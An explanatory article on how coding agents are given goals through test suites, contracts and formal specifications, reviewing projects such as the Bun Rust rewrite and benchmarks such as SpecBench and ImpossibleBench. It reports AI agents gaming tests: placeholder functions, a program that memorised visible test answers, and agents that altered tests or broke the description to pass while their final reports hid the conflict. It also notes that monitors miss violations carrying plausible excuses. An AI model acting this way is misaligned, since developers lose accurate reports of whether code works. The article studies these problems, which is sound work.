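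A *property-based test* checks a rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each one. One such rule is that applying the function twice gives the same result as applying it once. A program that reverses the list breaks this rule on most inputs. But both readings of "remove duplicates" obey it, because no duplicates remain after the first pass, so passing the test on a thousand random lists would not show which reading the program follows. *Fuzzing* is a cruder version in which a tool feeds the program random, often malformed inputs, usually just to see whether it crashes.

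A *conformance suite* is a set of tests shared by everyone who implements the same standard. One example is html5lib-tests, which is for programs that parse web pages. Browsers have to handle broken markup such as `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes the bold section before the paragraph inside it and then closes an italic section that never opened. The HTML5 standard specifies exactly how to interpret such mistakes, and the suite contains thousands of cases. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, notes that the tests don't depend on any one implementation, so anyone writing a new parser can use them, whatever the programming language.

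### The agent's loop

If an agent gets the remove-duplicates request along with the unit test above, its work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the request and the test, and writes a function that keeps one copy of each number.
2. It runs the test, which fails with the message "expected [1,3,4], got [1,2,3,4]".
3. It works out from the message that 2 should have disappeared altogether, and rewrites the function.
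4. It runs all the tests again, including those that passed before, in case the change broke something.

The failure message is more useful than a bare "failed" because it contains the user's intended answer. An agent that reads the test carefully enough may also find that answer in the first step.

On large projects, the developer also has to make test results easy for the agent to use. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, recommends printing only a few lines of output and saving the rest to a file, because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at once. His agents would spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the suite.

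### Information or extra attempts?

Tests give an agent information about the goal and let it discard failed attempts and try again. Retrying can help a lot even if the model learns nothing from the tests' contents. For example, if a model solves a problem 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the tests reliably identify a correct program, the chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But retries alone don't help a model that misreads "remove duplicates" the same way every time, because it needs to see the expected output.

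The early studies of test-driven prompting gave models both the tests and repeated attempts at passing them. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) built TGen, which starts from a set of tests and has a model revise its code until they all pass. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as more accurate and dependable code, but that improvement could come from either the tests or the repeated attempts. An experiment could separate the two by giving one group of agents the tests but only one attempt, and telling another group only whether each attempt passed.

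*LLM4TDD* (2023) had ChatGPT solve LeetCode programming puzzles, with tests added along the way. It took an average of eight prompts for every five tests, so ChatGPT often needed another attempt even after seeing the new test. Its solutions to eight problems failed LeetCode's own tests, although three of them had passed every test the researchers wrote. On the other five, ChatGPT got stuck repeating the same code despite the tests and retries.

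There is some evidence that the information in tests helps by itself. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated user's answers about proposed tests to choose among programs a model had already written. Accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points without the model revising its code, although the method did need several candidates to choose from. The typed-holes experiment by Blinn and colleagues separated the benefit of information from that of feedback more directly, but it used type definitions and compiler errors instead of tests. In TypeScript, most of GPT-4's improvement came from the added definitions and function types, before it received any error messages.

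None of these experiments measures how much a current coding agent gains from tests over prose alone. Rosa and colleagues plan to study how well developers can express their intent through tests, but their experiment won't measure that gain either, because every participant will use the same test-based tool. The projects below have no comparison group, but they show how much an agent can build with a large test suite and what such a suite can leave out.

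### HTML parsers

Emil Stenström wanted to see how far coding agents could get with a thorough test suite, so he had them write an HTML5 parser using html5lib-tests. According to Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, the first parser, written from a short request, passed less than 1% of the tests. After a couple of months of spare-time work and a complete restart, the finished library passed all of the more than 8,500 tests. Stenström reviewed the code and made design decisions but says he still doesn't know HTML5 properly, so the suite contained requirements he couldn't have written in a prompt.

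He then ran a tool that shows which lines of code the tests use, and found that no test reached large parts of the parser. He told the agent to delete those parts, reasoning that the tests covered everything important. This cut one component from 786 lines to 453. Afterwards he worried that he had removed too much, so he had the agent write a fuzzer, which did break the parser. The agent fixed each failure and added a test for it, until the parser could process 3 million generated pages without crashing. The original tests hadn't covered these crashes, but it isn't clear whether the deleted code would have prevented them.

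Others reused the suite for parsers in other languages. Willison used an agent to write a JavaScript version in about four and a half hours, with eight prompts. The agent's closing summary listed 8,892 tests as passed and 13, all involving scripts, as skipped. Willison had also given the agent Stenström's Python code and told it to base its plan on that, so the tests weren't its only source of information.

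Kyle Howells describes his Swift version in ikyle.me's *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*. His agent passed 1,763 of the 1,770 tests of page structure, labelled the other seven "remaining edge cases" and moved on to adding features. Howells struggled to make it go back, so he eventually had a second agent delete the code that skipped those tests. The last fix took only 34 lines. The finished parser passed 8,953 tests of all kinds, but a fuzzer then found that `<table></table><li><table></table>`, in the context of a drop-down menu, made it call itself forever. Shorter versions of the same input caused no trouble, which may be why no one had written a test for it.

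In both projects, the developer looked for gaps with a fuzzer that the agent had written. The fuzzer can find crashes, but it can't detect when the parser builds the wrong page from an input that the test suite doesn't include.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, and mistakes in managing memory kept causing leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

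On one version of Linux, Bun's suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on the Rust version. In the first automated run of the full suite, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

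The suite could also catch misreadings of the prose instructions. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This satisfied the instruction as worded, but the empty functions would have failed many of the tests. Sumner had the code-reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Another came from a line that looked the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the release version. As a result, a feature that refreshes a web page after each edit sometimes failed in that version, although it worked in the debug version.

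Besides the tests, two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong, and Sumner compared much of the new code with the old himself. After the merge, there were 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Almost all of this checking came from Bun's own team and Anthropic's tools.

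### A C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long. He reports that it could build the Linux operating system and that it passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites he used, though he doesn't say how many tests the suites contained.

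Building Linux was too large to work well as a single test. If the system failed, every agent found the same bug and tried to fix it. Carlini therefore had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files and the new compiler build the rest. If the system worked, the files built by the new compiler weren't the problem. If it didn't, the agents could have GCC build more of them until they found which ones caused the failure. Different agents could then work on different files.

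Programmers outside the project soon found mistakes that the suites had missed. The compiler silently produced wrong instructions for 14 of 101 random test programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, investigated the failures and shortened the programs that triggered them. One of the shortened programs essentially divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the answer without the remainder.

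Lattner (2026) argued in *The Claude C Compiler* that several design choices looked like attempts to pass tests, and doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite. Regehr's results suggest that the problem was shallower, at least for the part of C that his tools cover. After he had another coding agent fix 11 bugs, the compiler produced no more wrong instructions for about 200,000 random programs from each tool.

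Both tools test whether a compiler translates valid programs correctly. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler also accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that define two variables with the same name in the same place. The post attributes this to the model's training data, which is mostly code that compiles. Carlini's goal of building Linux may also have contributed, since a compiler can do that without ever rejecting an invalid program.

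### Why ports suit tests

In a port, the old program can supply the expected output for any input. If a test is missing, a developer can run both versions and compare the results, without having to decide what the right answer is. Bun's users, for example, found that the Rust version crashed on some text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the last byte, so Sumner's team made the Rust version do the same.

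When an old program defines what the new one should do, its accidental behaviour can become a requirement. One of Bun's tests contained 25,000 tables nested inside each other and was meant to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the whole thing successfully and failed the test. The test was unsound in the sense used earlier, since it rejected a good result. A developer has to recognise such cases. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an engineer who knows the code well and an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating Sumner's success.

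For a new product, somebody has to decide the expected outputs first. A developer building a tool to tidy mailing lists must decide whether "Anna Berg" and "anna berg" are duplicates before writing a test for them. Writing the test may prompt a decision that a prose request would have left open. But a developer who never thinks of capital letters won't write that test, and there is no older tool to compare with. Lattner similarly says that new kinds of software have no test suite because nobody has worked out the idea yet.

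### Who writes the tests?

People had spent years building the test suites for these projects before the agents started work. Most requests don't come with such a suite, so developers often have the agent write the tests too.

An agent that writes its own tests can catch some of its mistakes. If it understands that it should remove every number that appears more than once but forgets about empty lists, a test it writes separately may catch the slip. But if it misreads the request, the misreading affects both the code and the tests. An agent that thinks "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number will write code that turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4], and then a test that expects [1,2,3,4]. The test passes, and the agent reports success to the user. The risk is greater if the agent bases its tests on the finished code, since they may only record what the code does.

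Some systems try to make the tests more independent of the code. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) describes several, including AgentCoder, which has a separate agent write the tests. But if both agents start from the same ambiguous sentence, and language models tend to interpret it the same way, the second agent will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Comparing many programs and tests doesn't solve this either. Fakhoury and colleagues explain that CodeT favours programs that pass many of the generated tests, and tests that many of the programs pass. Suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests. Eight of the programs keep one copy of each repeated number, and eight of the tests require this. Each of those eight programs passes eight tests, while the two programs that remove every repeated number pass only two. CodeT would choose one of the eight,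 even if the user wanted [1,3,4].

A wrong test can also spoil correct code. *MineValiCoder* (2026) identifies this as a central problem when models write their own tests, because the agent revises its code to match whatever the tests expect. An agent whose code correctly returned [1,3,4] might change it to return [1,2,3,4] after failing a wrong test. MineValiCoder evaluates the code and the tests together to find the unreliable ones, which should help with isolated errors. Catching a misreading shared by the code and the tests requires expected outputs from another source, such as an older program, a published standard or a user who reads the tests before the agent relies on them.

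## Why can code pass its tests and still miss the goal?

A program the user doesn't want can also pass independent tests. Suppose a developer describes a function that removes every number occurring more than once. If the only test is that [5,5,6] gives [6], a program that deletes every 5 will pass, because the test checks too little. A test can also be too strict, for example by requiring the function to be named `drop_repeats` when the developer never mentioned that name. Or it can contradict the description, by expecting [1,2,3,2,4] to give [1,2,3,4].

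Tests that accept a wrong program are incomplete, and tests that reject a right one are unsound. Incomplete tests make *reward hacking* possible, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it stands for. The problem predates coding agents. Goodhart's law, named after an economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target. Coding agents are especially prone to it because they can run the same tests hundreds of times and keep whichever version scores best.

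### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks to measure how far test scores can mislead. The tasks ranged from a parser for the JSON data format, which took about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution, to an operating system kernel, which took about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a description and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times. The researchers then ran held-out tests, which the agent never saw.

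Each visible test covers a single feature, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and another filters the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The description already requires the features to work together, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers measure the difference:

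gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running models from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all of them got close to full marks on the visible tests, so you could tell little from those scores about which programs worked. The average gap with Claude Code was 43 to 48 points.

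Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any one project. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Some test sets were small, such as the one for the SQL database task, which had only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points.

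### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

Ordinary bugs would also produce a positive gap, though Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. A test that combines features has more ways to fail than a test of one feature. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time and the failures are independent. A test that needs five features then passes only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time, which is a gap of 18 percentage points without any gaming. Larger programs have more features to combine, so this kind of gap could grow with size too.

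The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures were features that didn't work together or unusual cases the agent had missed. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the database failure from deliberate reward hacking. The term could still apply, since a high score stood in for a working program, but what a developer should do depends on the cause. Better tests might fix the problem if the agent could have built a better program but the original tests steered it towards a worse one, whereas if the agent isn't capable of building the program, better tests will only reveal that.

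A direct way to tell these apart would be to give some agents the description without any tests. If their programs did just as well on the held-out tests, the visible tests had done no harm. The closest evidence in SpecBench is that working longer didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

In one attempt to write a C compiler, selecting programs by their test scores made the result worse. The agent worked inside AIDE, a search method that keeps many versions of a program and builds on the one with the best score on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE instead selected a version that only stored the answers to the visible tests, and so passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones.

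The same team had earlier studied agents that were trying to make code run faster. The agents' measure was the speed of a small piece of code on a graphics chip, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the agents' measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on training speed. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The measure seems to have become less useful as the agents kept pursuing it, although a small piece of code can become genuinely faster without noticeably speeding up training.

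All four SpecBench authors work at the company Weco AI, and three of them helped create AIDE. They therefore have an interest in how people evaluate coding agents, but the results don't particularly favour AIDE, which produced the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode.

### What tests miss in real projects

Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench on Carlini's C compiler, which his agents had built without seeing those tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, so nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, the weakness that Shape of Code had found.

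The researchers attribute this to the test suite used to develop the compiler, which checked that correct programs gave correct output but never that incorrect programs gave errors. The 14.5-point gap may understate the real difference, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite.

Tests for ordinary bug fixes also leave things out. SWE-bench is a benchmark of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a model has fixed them. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from an AI.

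Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to code style, which the tests didn't measure, but they also found changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, the acceptance rate for AI changes was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate.

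The agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore presents the result as a warning about test scores, not a limit on what agents can do. Part of the problem may be how the benchmark runs its tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), its checks skipped existing test files that the original fix hadn't changed, which made models look considerably better than they were.

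### Tests that demand more than the request

A model attempting a SWE-bench problem gets the reported issue and the project's code, but not the tests. This makes the problem hard to solve if the tests check a requirement that the issue omits. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers choose 500 problems that seemed fair, and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

Two years later, the company checked 138 of these problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. The share for all 500 problems is probably much lower, because OpenAI picked ones that a model often failed. The 82 or so flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full set.

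In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the code worked inside. One involved pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and comes with the code checker pylint. A user complained that it ignored type hints and wanted the diagram to show that a certain value was text. The project's developers fixed this with a new function, `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. A model could produce the diagram the user wanted and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

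In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the problem description didn't mention. For example, the mathematics library SymPy has a function, `nthroot_mod`, that finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this along with two other reported problems, and their tests covered all three. The model received only the report about x = 0, so it could fix that problem correctly and still fail the tests for the other two.

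The pyreverse test was unsound because no user cares about the name of an internal function. The SymPy tests were reasonable, since the developers did want all three fixes, but the description was underspecified. OpenAI first called such tests "wide", then shifted the focus to the description by renaming the category "underspecified prompts".

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after finding similar faults in it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the whole benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both groups reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

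OpenAI has a reason to look for tests that are too strict, because they lower its own models' scores. But the second audit also found tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The human engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

### Would showing the tests have helped?

Seeing the tests would probably have helped in both examples. A model that could read the pyreverse tests would see that they load `get_annotation`, and could use that name. The SymPy tests would show that the function had to do two further things. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that agents solved fewer SWE-bench problems when they couldn't see the tests. This may be because the tests contained requirements missing from the task descriptions, although agents that could see the tests could also check their work.

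Some models seem to have learned the missing requirements during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software introduced it. It had apparently learned this from public release notes. A model wouldn't have this information about a company's private code.

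Showing an agent the tests doesn't help with cases they leave out, and an agent that can see an incorrect test may break correct code to pass it.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong and colleagues created that situation by altering the tests for problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, so that no correct program could pass. In one puzzle, the program had to count the numbers in a range that met certain conditions. The right answer for one input was 2, but the altered test required 3. In other problems, they added a check that contradicted an existing one.

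The researchers told the agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 did so in 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered answer and 54% of those with two conflicting checks. It did so in only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one altered answer.

These figures include some faulty problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the alterations had broken the test files for 54 of 348 SWE-bench problems in one group and 66 of 348 in the other, for example because the file no longer compiled. The broken files could have lowered the rate, since no program can pass a test file that doesn't run, or raised it if an agent repaired a file and the researchers counted the repair as disobedience.

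Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and 20 very small tasks. Each task had four tests that agreed with the description and one that didn't. For instance, the description of a palindrome checker asked it to ignore punctuation and capital letters, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The table shows how often each model violated the description or changed the tests, out of 120 attempts:

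| Model | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |

The instructions told the agent to follow the description, but also that the task would count as accepted once every test passed. They didn't make clear which mattered more, so this experiment is weaker evidence of disobedience than ImpossibleBench. However, its instructions are probably closer to what developers write.

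In 97% of the 467 violations, the agent noticed the contradiction as it reasoned, according to two AI models that read the records, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself. But only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly to the user. Kimi K3 did so in 84% of its violations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none. The agent's report that all tests pass is true in these cases, but a developer who reads only that line will assume the program does what they described.

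### Are stronger models better or worse?

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally violated the description more often in ImpossibleBench, but in SpecBench stronger models had smaller gaps. The results are compatible because an agent can complete SpecBench tasks honestly but not ImpossibleBench tasks. In SpecBench, a more capable model is more likely to build a program that works, which raises its held-out score and shrinks the gap. In ImpossibleBench, no correct program can pass the tests, but extra skill can help a model find another way to pass.

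A low score on ImpossibleBench can therefore mean that the model respected the description, or that it tried to get around it and failed. Ozer and Nti's tasks are so easy that skill should hardly matter, yet the models' scores ranged from 0% to 100%, which suggests that developers trained them differently. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 violated the description less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, an exception to their general pattern.

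Newer evidence is mixed on whether models become more trustworthy as they improve. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests that Anthropic ran on its own models, reports a reward hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems for Claude Mythos Preview, down from 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, studied a different problem, access to published fixes for the benchmark's bugs. It found that newer models' scores fell more than older models' under stricter test conditions. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, dropped from 91.2% to 82.0%. The difference between newer and older models was smaller among GPT models.

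### What reduces the problem?

Adding more visible tests had mixed effects in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the SQL database task, rose by 25 points in the C compiler task, and barely changed in several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that could build the program but didn't know what to aim for, and can backfire when the program is too difficult. However, if the visible score includes the new, harder tests, the gap could shrink because that score falls, even if the program is no better.

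Contradictory tests respond better to changes in the instructions or in what the agent can do:

| Change | Effect on violations | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Almost none left, but agents solved fewer ordinary problems | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, short puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
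| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Zhong and colleagues |
| State that the description takes priority | Five models fell from 88% to 0% | Ozer and Nti |
| Warn that a person will review every change | Kimi K3 fell from 95% to 43%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75%, with no clear effect on three others | Ozer and Nti |

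In the sentence about priority, Ozer and Nti also told the agent to leave the bad test failing and said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. All seven models followed these instructions, and the agent reported the problem in 279 of 280 attempts. Ozer and Nti added this condition after seeing their first results, and the tasks were tiny, so the instructions may not work as well on a large project. In the two rows for stricter instructions, GPT-5 improved enormously on short puzzles but only modestly on SWE-bench, which gives some reason for doubt.

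Letting agents end the task by reporting a conflict worked much better on SWE-bench than instructions alone. The strict instructions had already told agents to stop and explain, but they normally had to try again after a failed test. These repeated attempts seem to have been part of the problem. On average, allowing them raised the share of ordinary problems that agents solved from 80% to 83%, but also raised violations from 33% to 38%.

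Another option is to find the contradiction before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this by looking for a machine-checked proof that the description and the tests conflict. Having a second AI model look for violations afterwards is less dependable. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, such monitors caught 86–89% of violations in the short puzzles but only 42–65% in SWE-bench. Some of the missed violations came with a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the code had to stay compatible with older versions.

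Asking an agent to review its own work had even less consistent results in the Weco team's earlier study. When the agent checked for reward hacking after each apparent improvement, the share of affected tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

If the tests check too little, permission to report a conflict won't help, because every test passes and the agent has nothing to report. A developer can keep some tests back, as SpecBench does, and run them once the agent has finished. This reveals a bad program but doesn't fix it. If the developer then shows the agent the failures and asks for another attempt, those tests are no longer hidden, so the next check needs new ones. The new tests also have to cover something the earlier ones didn't. Carlini's compiler could have passed thousands more held-out tests if they had all been valid programs, and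 its handling of invalid programs would still have gone untested.

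## Can contracts and formal specifications state the whole goal?

A contract applies to every input it covers, including ones that nobody thought to test. It usually has a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must meet. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition has three parts:

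- The result is one element shorter than the input.
- The elements before position k stay the same.
- The elements after position k move one place to the left.

For the list [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, only [1,2,4,5] meets all three conditions. Without the condition on length, [1,2,4] would pass too. With only the condition on length, [2,2,4,5] and [1,2,4,4] would also pass.

A mistake in the precondition can also leave a case uncovered. If the user wrote that k must be smaller than the length minus one, the contract would not cover removing the last element, and a program could do anything in that case without breaking the contract.

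An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true as the program runs. For example, a binary search tree keeps smaller values to the left, and every function that changes the tree must preserve that order. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a data structure can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions, so a person has less to review.

### Running a contract and proving it

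The simplest way to use a contract is to check it each time the function runs. If the check fails, the program can stop instead of passing on a wrong result. But some checks are slow. The contract for the [1,3,4] reading of "remove duplicates" counts how often each number in the result occurs in the input. With a million different numbers, that takes about a trillion comparisons. Other conditions, such as ones that refer to every possible whole number, can't run at all.

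A proof avoids both problems because it is finished before the program runs. Dafny's verifier searches for proofs automatically, and Verus does much the same for Rust programs. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks proofs that a person or model can write in explicit steps.

Automatic verifiers often need help with loops. Suppose a program goes through a list and copies each number that occurs only once in it. The programmer can supply the invariant "the result contains exactly the numbers from the part read so far that occur only once in the whole list". The verifier checks that this is true at the start, when nothing has been read and the result is empty, and that each step keeps it true. Once the program has read the whole list, the invariant implies that the result contains exactly the numbers that occur only once, however long the list is.

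If the verifier can't find a proof, the program may still be correct. It may only need a better invariant.

### Two contracts with gaps

Lahiri's contract for the [1,3,4] reading requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. The contract allows repeats, as the [1,1,3,4] example showed. A check by hand shows that it doesn't fix the order either, so for the input [1,2,3,2,4] it also accepts [4,3,1,1].

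Both gaps close if the contract also requires each number in the result to come later in the input than the number before it. This rejects [4,3,1,1] because 3 comes before 4 in the input, and it rejects [1,1,3,4] because the input has only one 1. Every input now has exactly one acceptable result. But if the user doesn't care about order, this contract is unsound, because it rejects [4,3,1]. For that user, the contract should instead require that no number appears twice in the result.

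The other example comes from a set of Dafny programs that GPT-4 wrote for short exercises. The task was to find the elements that two arrays share, and the contract required that:

- if a value is in the result, it is in both arrays
- no value appears twice in the result

The researchers who compiled the set had reviewed this contract and labelled it "strong". *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) showed that it was too weak. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the result should be [4,5], but the contract also accepts [4] and [5]. It also accepts the empty list for any two arrays, because an empty list contains no value that could break either rule.

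Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the contract by also requiring every shared value to be in the result. For these arrays, the contract then accepts only [4,5] and [5,4], both of which Lahiri counts as correct.

### Testing a contract

Lahiri found this gap with software that tests contracts automatically. It starts from inputs with known correct outputs, which a sound contract must accept. It then alters those outputs and counts how many of the altered versions the contract rejects:

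completeness score = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

The contract for shared elements scored 0.6. The method needs no finished program, so a developer could use it before anyone writes the code.

The software could process 64 of the set's 153 contracts, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. It found that at least two other "strong" contracts were too weak. One was meant to specify the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so a program could return a million for a list of small numbers and still satisfy it. In three more cases, the software reported that a contract rejected a correct output, but the mistake was in the test, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

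The score also depends on how the software alters the outputs, and someone has to decide which alterations count as mistakes. For lists, Lahiri's software removed an element or inserted a random one but never changed the order, so it couldn't have revealed that the contract for [1,3,4] doesn't specify the order. If it had changed the order, the corrected contract for shared elements would have scored lower for accepting [5,4], even though that is a right answer.

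Endres and colleagues measured completeness by testing postconditions on faulty programs instead of altered outputs. They asked GPT-4 to write postconditions for the HumanEval exercises. When a postcondition had to cover the whole task, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When it had to cover only one aspect, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52%.

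In one exercise, the program had to replace single spaces with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4 stated the full rule incorrectly. Its simpler postcondition, that the result contains no spaces, was correct but would also accept an empty string.

### Catching real bugs

Endres and colleagues also tested whether such postconditions could catch bugs in Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from Java projects. GPT-4 and the open model StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per function for each of two prompts. Both prompts included the code's comments and surrounding code, and one also included the faulty function. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed all the tests on the fixed one.

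Together, the models caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. GPT-4 caught 47 of them with its better prompt. One bug was in a function that wraps text to a given width. The function's comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, but the code indented later lines so far that some exceeded it. GPT-4 turned the comment into a check on line length, which exposed the bug.

A developer using this method wouldn't have the fixed version to show which postconditions to trust. With GPT-4's better prompt, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% were correct, so nearly half of those that ran would have raised false alarms. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than these 2023 models. The study is still evidence that a comment can contain a requirement the code violates, and that a model can turn that requirement into a check.

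### Writing specifications and writing proofs

Newer benchmarks test whether models can write specifications in Lean, along with programs and proofs that the programs are correct. VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, has 189 small tasks and scores the specification, program and proof separately. *CLEVER* (2025) adapts 161 HumanEval problems. For each problem, a model has to write a specification from the prose description and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. The model also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification.

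Scores have risen quickly. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran CLEVER with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. *SpecGuard*, which the previous section mentioned as a way to find contradictory tests, also includes a test of specification writing on 187 VERINA tasks. The table gives the best result for each part:

| Benchmark and source | Specifications | Proofs |
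|---|---|---|
| VERINA, Ye and colleagues | 52.3% (o3) | 4.9% (o3), or 20.1% for a specialised prover with up to 64 rounds of revision |
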